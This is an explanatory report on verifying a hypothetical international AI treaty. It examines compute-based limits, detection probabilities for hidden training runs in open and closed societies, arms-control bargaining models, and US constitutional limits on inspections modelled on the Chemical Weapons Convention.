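# Unequal burden of AI treaty verification on open and closed societies

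## What an AI treaty would check, and what "open" and "closed" mean

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks whether the others are keeping it. Arms control treaties have used satellites, inspectors, seals on equipment and exchanges of data to do this. If governments agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), they would also need verification, because a state that kept to the limit while a rival ignored it could fall behind in a technology of great economic and military value. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that states can agree to more when they are able to check on one another.

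An old worry is that such checking burdens open and closed societies unequally. A democracy has newspapers, courts, and private companies with rights against the state, so much of what it does is already visible, and much of what inspectors want to see is legally protected. An authoritarian government can put a site off limits and order everyone involved to keep quiet. A separate worry is that equipment foreign inspectors install to monitor AI developers might help such a government monitor the rest of its population.

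### What a limit might forbid

Developers train a large AI model by running a program over huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the results improve. Copies of the finished model then do the work that users ask for. A treaty could apply at almost any point in this process. It could cap the size of a single training run, freeze the number of chips a country may operate, ban a particular ability (such as an AI system designing its own successors), require tests before release, or restrict how armed forces use the model.

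Some of these rules would be much harder to check than others. Inspectors could check a cap on chips by counting them. To check a ban on an ability, they would need the model itself and a test that its developer could not game. Rules on military use are probably the hardest to check. A missile battery looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approves each launch, so inspectors could tell only from the records of command decisions.

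Much of the work is turning a political aim such as "no dangerous AI", which can't be checked as stated, into what Shih and colleagues call "concrete, checkable claims", such as "no training run above this size, at any site, before this date". They distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which seem to mean relying, respectively, on people with access, on technical evidence that a statement is true, and on the chips and data centres themselves. They treat the three as complementary and acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

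### Why proposals centre on compute

Compute here means the specialised chips on which developers train and run large AI models, and the data centres that hold those chips. Training also takes data, methods and skilled people, but anyone can copy data and methods onto a drive, and people can work almost anywhere. Chips are physical, and few companies can make the advanced ones. In large numbers, they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

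Some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations (a hypothetical figure; the European Union's AI Act already applies extra duties to general-purpose models from 10^25). Nvidia's H100, a chip on sale since 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The forbidden run would then take

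10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in a month. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, cooling included, it would draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. That is hard to hide. But a cheat with 10,000 chips could do the same work in about 290 days on 14 megawatts, which is an unremarkable load for an industrial site. Patience buys concealment, in other words, and it does so in any country.

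Compute has other weaknesses as a measure. Newer chips do more work per watt. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year unless the parties lower it. The number of operations that go into a model is also only a rough guide to what it can do. Proposals centre on compute anyway because the alternatives are harder to count.

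### Declared sites and undeclared ones

A compute treaty would probably begin with a declaration, in which each state formally reports to the other parties the sites, chips or training runs that the treaty covers. Two different tasks would follow.

One task is to check that the declaration is correct. This check is limited to a known site, where inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with sales records, and look for signs that the machines are doing the work the operator reported. The last step is the difficult one because the same chips can run a permitted weather model in the morning and a forbidden training run at night. It also brings inspectors closest to what the host wants to protect, and access good enough to prove compliance may reveal secrets that an adversary can use (the transparency-security trade-off).

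The other job is to check that the declaration is complete, which would mean ruling out a forbidden cluster anywhere in the country. No inspectorate can search every warehouse and military base, so inspectors would depend on clues from outside the inspection system, such as satellite pictures, power consumption, missing chips, spies, or engineers who reveal what they know. In this report, "background detection" means the chance that a violation comes to light in this way, without any inspection.

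Most of the argument about open and closed societies concerns completeness, meaning whether a state has declared all its relevant sites. Two states may admit inspectors to their declared sites on the same terms, yet a hidden site may be much more likely to be discovered in one than in the other. Even a list of declared sites can be disputed where civilian and military work share buildings and staff, as they may under military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and research.

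### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

None of this verification machinery exists. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI development. A limit would mean little without the United States and China, which now talk about the subject but are a long way from negotiating a treaty.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, from the Chinese university's security studies centre. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said it would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. The two countries held the first session in September as part of their existing trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce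 ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

During those talks, on September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented the idea as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and on September 26 Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that both sides had agreed to set up the channel and hold another round of the dialogue in November.

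The U.S.-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Instead, the two governments issued parallel statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council described an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the American term, although the Chinese statement did not use it. The difference in wording is small, but a treaty would need both sides to sign one definition of what it covers.

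Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also told NBC that he and Xi had favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*,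 2026).

These measures provide very little of what verification needs. Governments choose what to report through an incident channel, and nobody checks the reports. The military understanding governs how AI is used, and compliance with that kind of rule is the hardest for outsiders to observe. Shared testing methods are the most promising, because two states cannot verify a rule about what models can do until they agree on how to measure those capabilities.

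The United States and China are in dispute over compute, which is what a treaty would most likely count. Stanciuc reported that the American side kept chip export controls out of the September talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened those controls, with new limits on the overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

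The current reluctance also comes from the United States rather than China, contrary to what the worry about closed states would suggest. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump said then that he wanted to preserve the American lead. But a call for safeguards is easy to make, and it is no evidence that China would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

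### What makes a society open

An open society, in this report, is a state where press, courts, markets and public records reveal much without the government's consent. A closed society is a state that can suppress most such sources. Both are matters of degree, and an outsider can judge them from features that do not depend on what a government calls itself:

- Can newspapers publish what the government would rather keep quiet, and stay in business?
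- Do courts rule against the state, and are their files public?
- Must companies publish accounts, and must builders file plans that a neighbour can read?
- Does the law protect an employee who reports wrongdoing, and does it do so when the matter is secret?

Calling a country a democracy is a poor substitute for answering these questions. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 offers no public-interest defence to an official who leaks, and the United States kept the existence of its spy satellite agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, classified from 1961 to 1992. Democracies routinely run classified programmes, and a forbidden AI project inside one would have much of the same protection. China jails journalists, but its listed companies file accounts and its public bodies publish tenders, so a patient reader can still learn a fair amount about the country. Openness also varies within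 a state. A country may be open about its commercial data centres but secretive about its military ones, and the military ones may matter more for a treaty.

### Open politics and closed models

In the AI industry, "open" has another meaning. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download it, run it and examine its internals. In this sense, China is more open than the United States. The leading American laboratories keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while Chinese companies release the best open-weight models. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

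Published weights help a verifier somewhat. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, well under the hypothetical cap above. Outsiders can confirm the first figure from the published files, but they have to take the company's word for the second. The files also contain nothing about models that DeepSeek did not release, or about where anyone else in China keeps chips.

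The United States and China are transparent about different things. An American laboratory hides its model, but its data centres appear in planning files, utility hearings and local newspapers. A Chinese laboratory may give its model away, while the state controls most of what outsiders learn about its data centres. Information about data centres matters more for ruling out hidden sites, so openness in this report refers to the society, not the model.

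The mismatch does affect who would lose by inspection. An inspector who sees model weights would learn a trade secret at a Californian company that keeps them private, but may learn nothing new at a Hangzhou company that has already published them. A treaty that banned the release of powerful weights would instead mainly burden Chinese firms. Both effects follow from business strategy, which companies can change in a year, and have little to do with democracy.

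### Three claims that people run together

People who say that AI verification would be unfair to democracies, or dangerous in dictatorships, are usually making some mixture of three claims.

The burden claim is that verification would make open societies give up more money, secrets, legal protection for their citizens and companies, and freedom of action than closed ones. The concealment claim is that a closed society would be less likely to be caught cheating under the same inspection rules. The repression claim is that a monitoring system would strengthen the surveillance powers of an authoritarian host government.

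An AI treaty may burden open societies more, and closed societies may find it easier to hide violations, but either can be true without the other. If a treaty required only a yearly declaration, no party would carry a heavy burden, yet a closed state could hide a cluster with far less fear of a leak. If a reliable method of tracing chips exposed every large cluster on earth, the closed state would lose its advantage in hiding. Inspectors would still have to enter the declared sites, however, and if most of those belonged to private American firms with valuable secrets and good lawyers, the open society would still bear the heavier burden.

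A closed state may be able to hide violations more easily than an open one, but it may also reveal more when it admits inspectors. An inspector in Virginia may learn little about a data centre that the county planning board and the local press have not already published. The same visit in a closed country could expose things that its government has kept from everyone, including its own citizens. This would partly explain why closed states resist inspection even when they are not cheating.

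A verification system could burden the parties equally and catch their violations equally often, yet still enable repression. For example, it might give a host government a register of every engineer who uses a large computer. The governments negotiating the treaty would not object to this, and the engineers, who would, have no part in the negotiations.

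## Why the same inspections give unequal assurance

Let b be the chance that background detection exposes a violation of an AI treaty, and s the chance that inspectors catch it. A cheat escapes only if both fail. If the two are independent, so that a failure of one makes a failure of the other no likelier, the cheat escapes with probability (1 − b)(1 − s), and the chance of detection is

P = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − s).

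The same multiplication works for any pair of independent checks. In an example from *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a cheat with a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both.

In this illustrative example, two states differ only in how much information leaks out of them. A hidden training run has a 60% chance of surfacing without inspectors in the open state and a 20% chance in the closed one. The treaty's parties want to be 90% sure of catching a violation, so the chance of escape must be 10%. If s is the chance that inspectors catch a run that would not otherwise surface, the open state requires 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.1, so s = 0.75. The closed state requires 0.8 × (1 − s) = 0.1, so s = 0.875.

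| | Open state (b = 0.6) | Closed state (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| s needed for 90% detection | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Chance of escape if s = 0.75 in both | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of escape if s = 0.875 in both | 5% | 10% |

With the same inspections, the closed state escapes detection twice as often as the open one, entirely because of the difference in background (0.8 against 0.4). Better inspections do not change this ratio, but they make it matter less. At s = 0.95, the closed state would escape 4% of the time and the open state 2%.

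The difference could affect whether a government decides to cheat. Suppose it weighs the gain from escaping detection against the penalty for getting caught. With a 10% chance of escape, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the penalty, but with a 20% chance, the gain only has to be more than four times the penalty.

Nobody has good estimates of b or s for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips as detectable, but acknowledges that the number is based on a single analysis of open sources. Intelligence agencies may do better.

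The value of b also depends on how long the secret must be kept. If 60% and 20% are the chances of a leak over a year, and a leak is equally likely at any time, then the chances over one month are only about 7% and 2%. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish the hypothetical forbidden run described earlier in a month. Building such a cluster takes much longer, and news of the construction can leak too. But if a state already owns the chips legally and misuses them for a month, journalists in any kind of society have very little time to find out.

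### Equal rules or equal assurance

Negotiators can aim for equal rules (the same inspection rights and duties for every party) or equal assurance (the same probability of catching a violation, whichever party commits it). The table shows that they can't have both unless background detection is the same everywhere.

Equal rules favour the closed state. With s at 0.75 in both countries, the closed state gets 90% assurance about the open state, which gets only 80% in return. Equal assurance would require more intrusion in the closed state, such as extra visits, shorter notice or access to more kinds of site. If each visit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, the open state needs two visits and the closed state three. The closed government would call this discrimination, with some justification, because the treaty would treat it worse than its rival before either had done anything wrong.

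The parties could instead inspect everyone at the level needed for the closed state. The rules would then be equal and nobody's assurance would fall below 90%, but the open state, where detection would reach 95%, would undergo more inspection than its rival needs. The concealment claim can lead to the burden claim in this way, because an open society may accept extra intrusion at home in exchange for the same intrusion abroad.

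Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest closed government to clear itself. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and then inspectors with s = 0.75 find nothing and nothing leaks. By Bayes' rule, the rival's suspicion should fall to about 2.4% if the state is open, but only to 4.8% if it is closed. The underlying problem, as Harack and colleagues describe it, is that a government can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one.

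A government that is 95% sure its rival is complying may still plan for the 5% chance that it isn't. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a comparison with nuclear verification by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that the graver a technology's possible consequences, the harder governments find it to dismiss worst cases.

### When leaks guide the inspectors

The formula assumes that b and s are independent, which is doubtful. A government that can keep its engineers quiet can probably also remove evidence from a site before a visit, so inspectors would tend to miss the same violations as the press. In the extreme case, background sources miss everything that inspectors miss, and so add nothing. With s at 0.75, detection would then be 75% in both the open and the closed state. The concealment advantage would disappear because assurance about the open state had dropped from 90%, with no gain in assurance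 about the closed one.

Leaks and inspections might also each detect what the other misses. For example, a builder's photograph might reveal a hidden site that inspectors limited to declared sites would never find. If the two sources overlapped as little as possible, the same values of b and s would give 100% detection in the open state and 95% in the closed one. So without knowing how the sources are related, one can say only that detection lies between 75% and 100% in the open state, and between 75% and 95% in the closed one.

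Background sources can also tell inspectors where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that news reports and social media posts could expose the construction of hidden data centres, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could therefore learn more in an open state than in a closed one, even if both grant identical access. Suppose planning records and rumours help inspectors reach s = 0.75 in the open state, while in the closed state they have no such leads and reach only 0.5. The closed state then escapes detection 40% of the time, four times as often as the open one.

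An open society also produces false rumours, and inspectors would waste some of their visits on them. The formula counts only correct detections, so it leaves out these wasted visits. They probably offset part of the benefit of leads, but seem unlikely to offset all of it.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

More inspectors could help overcome a closed state's secrecy, but states often refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why. It starts from the puzzle that rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though doing so could save them money. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could dispel the fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

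The transparency-security trade-off is that what inspectors learn may also help their own side in a war or an arms race. Missile telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, is an example. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the data needed to measure how heavy a load a missile can carry, which the SALT II treaty limited, also help in estimating the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit.

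The formal model has two states, A and B. B can arm in secret, and A wants to prevent it. In each period they bargain over a prize worth 1. A can offer B a share or end the bargaining with a costly step, such as attacking B or building up its own arms. Coe and Vaynman call B "open" or "closed" according to whether it admits monitoring, whatever kind of society it is, so "inspected" and "uninspected" are less likely to mislead here. The values in the right-hand column are illustrative and satisfy the model's assumptions.

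| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one; all periods together are worth 1/(1 − δ) | 0.9 (total: 10) |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that the attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ_c | Chance that A detects an attempt when B is uninspected | b |
| τ_o | Chance that A detects an attempt when B is inspected | P |
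| W_n^A, W_n^B | Value of conflict to A and to B after B has armed | 1.5 and 8 |
| W_c^A, W_c^B | Value of conflict if B has not armed and is uninspected | 5.5 and 4 |
| W_o^A, W_o^B | Value of conflict if B has not armed and is inspected | Depends on what inspectors learn |
| V_c^A, V_c^B | What A and B can expect without a deal | 5.5 and 4 |
| S | Surplus from a deal, 1/(1 − δ) − V_c^A − V_c^B | 0.5 |

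Without a deal, B would try to arm whenever it could. Success would raise its conflict value by 4, so an attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36, more than the 0.1 B gives up to make it. A prefers conflict to waiting for B to arm. Conflict leaves the two with 9.5 out of a possible 10, so a deal would save 0.5.

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal without inspectors:

δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W_n^B − V_c^B) − k.

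The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left side is what B risks by cheating. A can reward compliance with at most the surplus S. B loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds (probability λ), since A then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it anyway (probability τ_c(1 − λ)).

With the numbers above, the condition becomes 0.045 + 0.405τ_c ≥ 0.26, so A must be able to detect at least 53% of attempts. Without inspectors, the open state in the earlier example, where b is 0.6, would meet this threshold, but the closed state, where b is 0.2, would not.

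The detection threshold rises with the stakes. If arming would give B a conflict value of 9 instead of 8, and leave A with 0.5, A would have to detect 75% of attempts. The open state would then need inspectors too. AI might be such a case if an early lead lasted.

Admitting inspectors changes two things at once. Detection rises from τ_c to τ_o. But A may also learn something useful for a conflict, in which case W_o^A is higher than W_c^A and W_o^B is lower than W_c^B. A deal with inspectors must therefore pass two tests. It must deter secret cheating, under the same kind of condition as before but with τ_o and the new conflict values. It must also satisfy

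1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The second test is whether the inspections are safe for B. B can expel the inspectors and start arming at any time, and in this example doing so is worth about 4.29 to it. A deal has to leave B at least that much, so A can have at most 5.71 of the total of 10. If the inspectors' discoveries make conflict worth more than 5.71 to A, no division satisfies both sides. Conflict was worth 5.5 to A before any inspections, so the discoveries can raise that value by only about 4% before a deal becomes impossible.

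This limit does not depend on how good the inspectors are. B would still reject an inspectorate that caught every violation if it leaked too much. Coe and Vaynman prove that if nothing leaked, some level of inspection short of perfection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

### Secrecy as an asset

The model supports the view that closed societies bear the heavier burden of verification, because inspection takes away secrecy that open societies have already given up. This view contradicts the complaint that verification is unfair to democracies.

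Coe and Vaynman compare two states that host inspections. In one, a free press reports on military, economic and political affairs, and civilian firms run the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps keep the regime in power. Inspectors in the second state could learn about its other weapons, the real condition of its economy, corruption, or dissent among its officers. Harack and colleagues describe the extreme case of openness, in which a rival's intelligence has already exposed everything that inspectors might see by accident. The trade-off between verification and secrecy then disappears, since "there is nothing more to reveal".

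An extension of the worked case shows how much this could matter. Take the closed state with b = 0.2, and suppose that inspections with detection chance s shift an amount ℓ × s of conflict value from B to A. The leakage rate, ℓ, is high when the host has many secrets near the inspected sites. (Coe and Vaynman do not specify the relationship; a straight line is the simplest assumption.)

| Leakage rate ℓ | Lowest s that deters cheating | Highest s that is safe for the host | Range for a deal |
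|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 1 | Wide |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Very narrow |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | None |

A closed society may thus be at a double disadvantage, because its rival needs more inspection to reach the same assurance and each inspection gives away more. Because inspections give away information, refusing them is weak evidence of cheating. In the model, a state without a deal keeps inspectors out to protect its position in a conflict, even though its rival already knows that it is arming. Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes, and Coe and Vaynman think it did so for a similar reason.

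The open state also suffers from its rival's secrecy. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman model two states that can both arm and monitor each other. A single surplus must then be large enough to keep both from cheating, and if the trade-off is too severe for either one, there is no deal. Suppose each side's temptation is 0.26, as before, and neither admits inspectors. Two open societies with b = 0.6 would need a surplus of about 0.9, an open and a closed one about 1.5, and two closed ones about 2.1. The United States and China, the pairing that matters most for AI, are an open and a closed society.

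The counterclaim is persuasive about military and political secrets, but it leaves out other losses that inspection can cause. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring itself is practically free, and their model does not include a company's property rights or an employee's privacy. According to the burden claim, these are among the main things democracies would lose. A closed state could give up more secrets while an open state gave up more legal protection, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

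Open societies also have secrets left to protect, including military ones. Public records about a data centre won't contain the laboratory's code, which Harack and colleagues consider plausibly the most sensitive item a developer would have to declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspections risk leaking more when AI data centres sit on military installations, and that holds in any country. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces, despite its free press and parliament, because inspectors would have seen how weak they were.

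Among other things, a closed government would lose the ability to hide corruption from its own citizens. A negotiator has to take that loss seriously because it may decide whether the government signs, but someone judging whether the treaty is fair does not have to count it.

### How better tools can make access harder to get

Automated analysis could find more violations with fewer inspectors in the building. But Vaynman (2021) argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that better monitoring technologies do not always make arms control easier, because they also affect what else a state can learn. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this idea to AI and adds a feedback loop.

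Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would not cap these runs, but it would give each side warning of what the other was doing. Operators would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would check them. Even a series of routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is. An analyst with good AI tools could combine these with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and scientific publications. The host also has to worry about better tools in future, because its rival can store the data and analyse them again in five years.

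The loop begins when a host responds to this risk by handing over less data, which leaves its rival less sure that the host is complying. Better analysis may restore some of that certainty, but it also makes the remaining data more revealing, so the host becomes more cautious still. Meanwhile, the rival's politicians and security officials can use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. How much doubt is tolerable is a political judgement. In 1963, for example, Moscow offered three nuclear inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and seismologists chose neither number. The higher standard requires more access, which revives the host's fear of spying.

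In the worked case, if new tools doubled the leakage rate ℓ from 0.2 to 0.4, the range of acceptable inspections would shrink from 0.44–1 to 0.47–0.53. At 0.6, no inspection would be acceptable, so stronger monitoring would end the deal. Tools that improved detection more than they increased leakage would instead lower ℓ. Daley accepts that remote sensing and automated analysis can reduce intrusion, but considers this only half of their effect. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful and expect workable trade-offs for most of the AI agreements they examine, partly because some technical checks could confirm compliance while disclosing little else. Daley's own remedy also depends on separating proof of compliance from other information, and he calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

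He does not distinguish open from closed societies, but the loop probably works differently in each. Analysts make this kind of inference by combining treaty data with other sources, and an open society supplies far more of those. An analyst could match a power reading from a data centre in Virginia with utility filings, job advertisements and published research. The same reading from a closed state might be almost all the analyst had. If so, the information an open society has already disclosed would make each new disclosure more revealing, the opposite of what the counterclaim assumes.

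## How privacy, property and constitutional law limit inspection in democracies

In a democracy, a treaty that allows foreign inspectors into private data centres binds only the government. The company that owns a data centre has rights against its own state, so the government must get the company's consent or use a legal power to compel access. The courts decide the limits of that power.

The nearest working example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. The U.S. Senate (1997) approved it by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry them out. Congress took another 18 months to pass the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which governs inspections in the United States. If the United States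 joined an AI treaty, its lawyers would probably start from that law, since the same Constitution would apply.

### From the request to the door

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to inspections of business premises. A treaty can't override the amendment. For routine inspections, the Court accepts an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of wrongdoing if officials chose the site by neutral rules. Officials can inspect without a warrant only in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court listed four (selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard) and declined to add hotels. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation, so inspectors would probably need a warrant if the owner refused.

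Suppose Congress copied the chemical weapons procedure for AI, and an international inspectorate picked a declared data centre in Virginia for a routine visit.

1. The inspectorate notifies the US government, which normally has six hours to send the owner and operator a written notice. The notice names the inspectors and explains why they chose the site.
2. The government asks for consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason".
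3. If the company refuses, the government may ask a judge for an administrative warrant, usually at a hearing without the company. The judge must grant it promptly if the government shows that the treaty is in force, that it covers the site, and that the inspectorate followed the selection rules.
4. The inspectors enter with an FBI agent. Environmental and workplace safety officials may not join them, which reduces the risk that a treaty visit will expose the company to unrelated penalties.
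5. A company that still blocks an authorised inspection faces a fine of up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly obstructs it can go to prison for up to a year. The company can also challenge the law's constitutionality in court.

This is a fairly light burden. The judge has little discretion, and the fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, though the prison term isn't. The law's cap on some kinds of routine inspection, 20 a year for the whole country, is a more serious limit. A similar cap in an AI law could prevent the extra visits that equal assurance might require.

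Undeclared sites are much harder to inspect. Under the convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. But if the owner of an American site refuses, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. An unusual electricity bill might not be enough. Better evidence might come from a rival's spies, and the rival may not want to show it to an American judge. The US government would also have to argue for a foreign search of an American company, and if it disliked the request, it could argue badly or not apply at all.

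The delay may matter more for computers than for chemicals. Traces of a nerve agent can persist for weeks, but an operator can erase a server's logs in minutes. Chips are harder to remove, so inspectors who arrive late could still find a hidden cluster even if they could no longer tell what it was used for.

These legal protections do not cover the government's own buildings. The Fourth Amendment gives rights to people and companies, not to a military data centre. If an American administration wanted to hide a forbidden project, it would rely on secrecy and its power to refuse inspectors, and it would not need to involve a judge.

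### What inspectors may see and take away

Under the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may examine anything at a site that bears on compliance, including records and equipment. But they may not inspect financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. This probably hinders chemical inspections little, because inspectors mainly want to know what a plant makes and how much. The limit on research data would matter more at an AI laboratory, where training code and experiment logs might be the best evidence of what a training run was for. To give inspectors access, an AI treaty would have to name such data expressly, and companies would lobby hard against that.

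The Senate and Congress also banned inspectors from sending any sample abroad for analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the ban was meant to protect national security and commercial secrets, but supporters of the convention feared that other countries would weaken it by adopting similar rules. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, Chayes (2006), a law professor and former under secretary of the US Air Force, described the ban as a major problem in practice.

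For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on sending chips, logs or model weights to a foreign laboratory. Foreign experts could still run tests in the United States, but they would need to either trust the equipment there or bring their own and persuade the host that it wasn't a spying device.

Cloud computing also makes inspection harder, because the company that runs the machines may not know what its customers do with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing, which encrypts or isolates data during processing so that even the operator can't read it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies constitutional law to this problem, though it covers domestic monitoring of cloud companies rather than treaty inspections.

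Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. Lu thinks the doctrine covers records such as how much computing power a customer bought and when, but probably not encrypted code, training data or models. The government could then learn without a warrant that 50,000 chips had run for three weeks, but would probably need one to learn whether they had trained a weather model or a forbidden one. The law would therefore give the most protection to the information that inspectors find hardest to get by other means.

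Lu argues that a statute ordering cloud companies to inspect their customers' work might make the companies government agents, bound by the Fourth Amendment. She also sees a First Amendment problem, since the amendment protects companies from some kinds of compelled speech. An order to report chip-hours would probably be upheld, because companies would be reporting plain facts. An order to judge whether a model could be dangerous is more doubtful, and an order to write decryption software would probably be compelled speech.

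Other lawyers could reasonably disagree. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption creates no new right to privacy, because it resembles translating a text into another language, and Lu acknowledges that the courts have not settled the question. The Supreme Court has since decided *Chatrie*, a case about police searches of phone location data, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* examines. A treaty law could also provide for warrants, which would meet much of the Fourth Amendment objection, but an operator that doesn't hold the encryption key couldn't decrypt the data even under a warrant.

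### Paying for lost secrets

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for disclosing one. The 1998 law extends this protection to leaks by international inspectors. A company that suspects a leak can sue the United States after giving a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy. If the company presents enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove the claim, which is difficult when an inspector could have leaked the secret from memory.

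The court also considers whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That would be weak evidence in AI, where rival developers often arrive at similar methods within months and a company could easily mistake coincidence for theft.

Taxpayers would pay the compensation at first, and it could be very large if an AI laboratory's main training methods leaked. The law then requires the government to recover the money and to impose sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector responsible and at least five on a foreign government that knowingly helped. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a single leak could lead the United States to sanction the rival whose cooperation the treaty depended on.

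Monitoring equipment raises a separate property question. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept a cable television box on her roof, and that the box's size did not matter. A permanent monitoring device on a company's premises might also count as a taking, although the compensation for the space alone would be small. Occasional visits are less likely to count as takings, because the Court indicated in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that ordinary government inspections usually would not.

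### Refusing inspectors on national security grounds

Congress also gave the president power to turn inspectors away from any facility if he decides that a visit may threaten national security. The provision remains in the U.S. Code and conflicts with the treaty, under which a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The convention makes allowance for constitutional rules on searches and lets the host cover up sensitive items unrelated to chemical weapons, but it doesn't let a government keep inspectors out altogether.

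No president had used this power by 2006, according to Chayes. That is weak evidence of restraint, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

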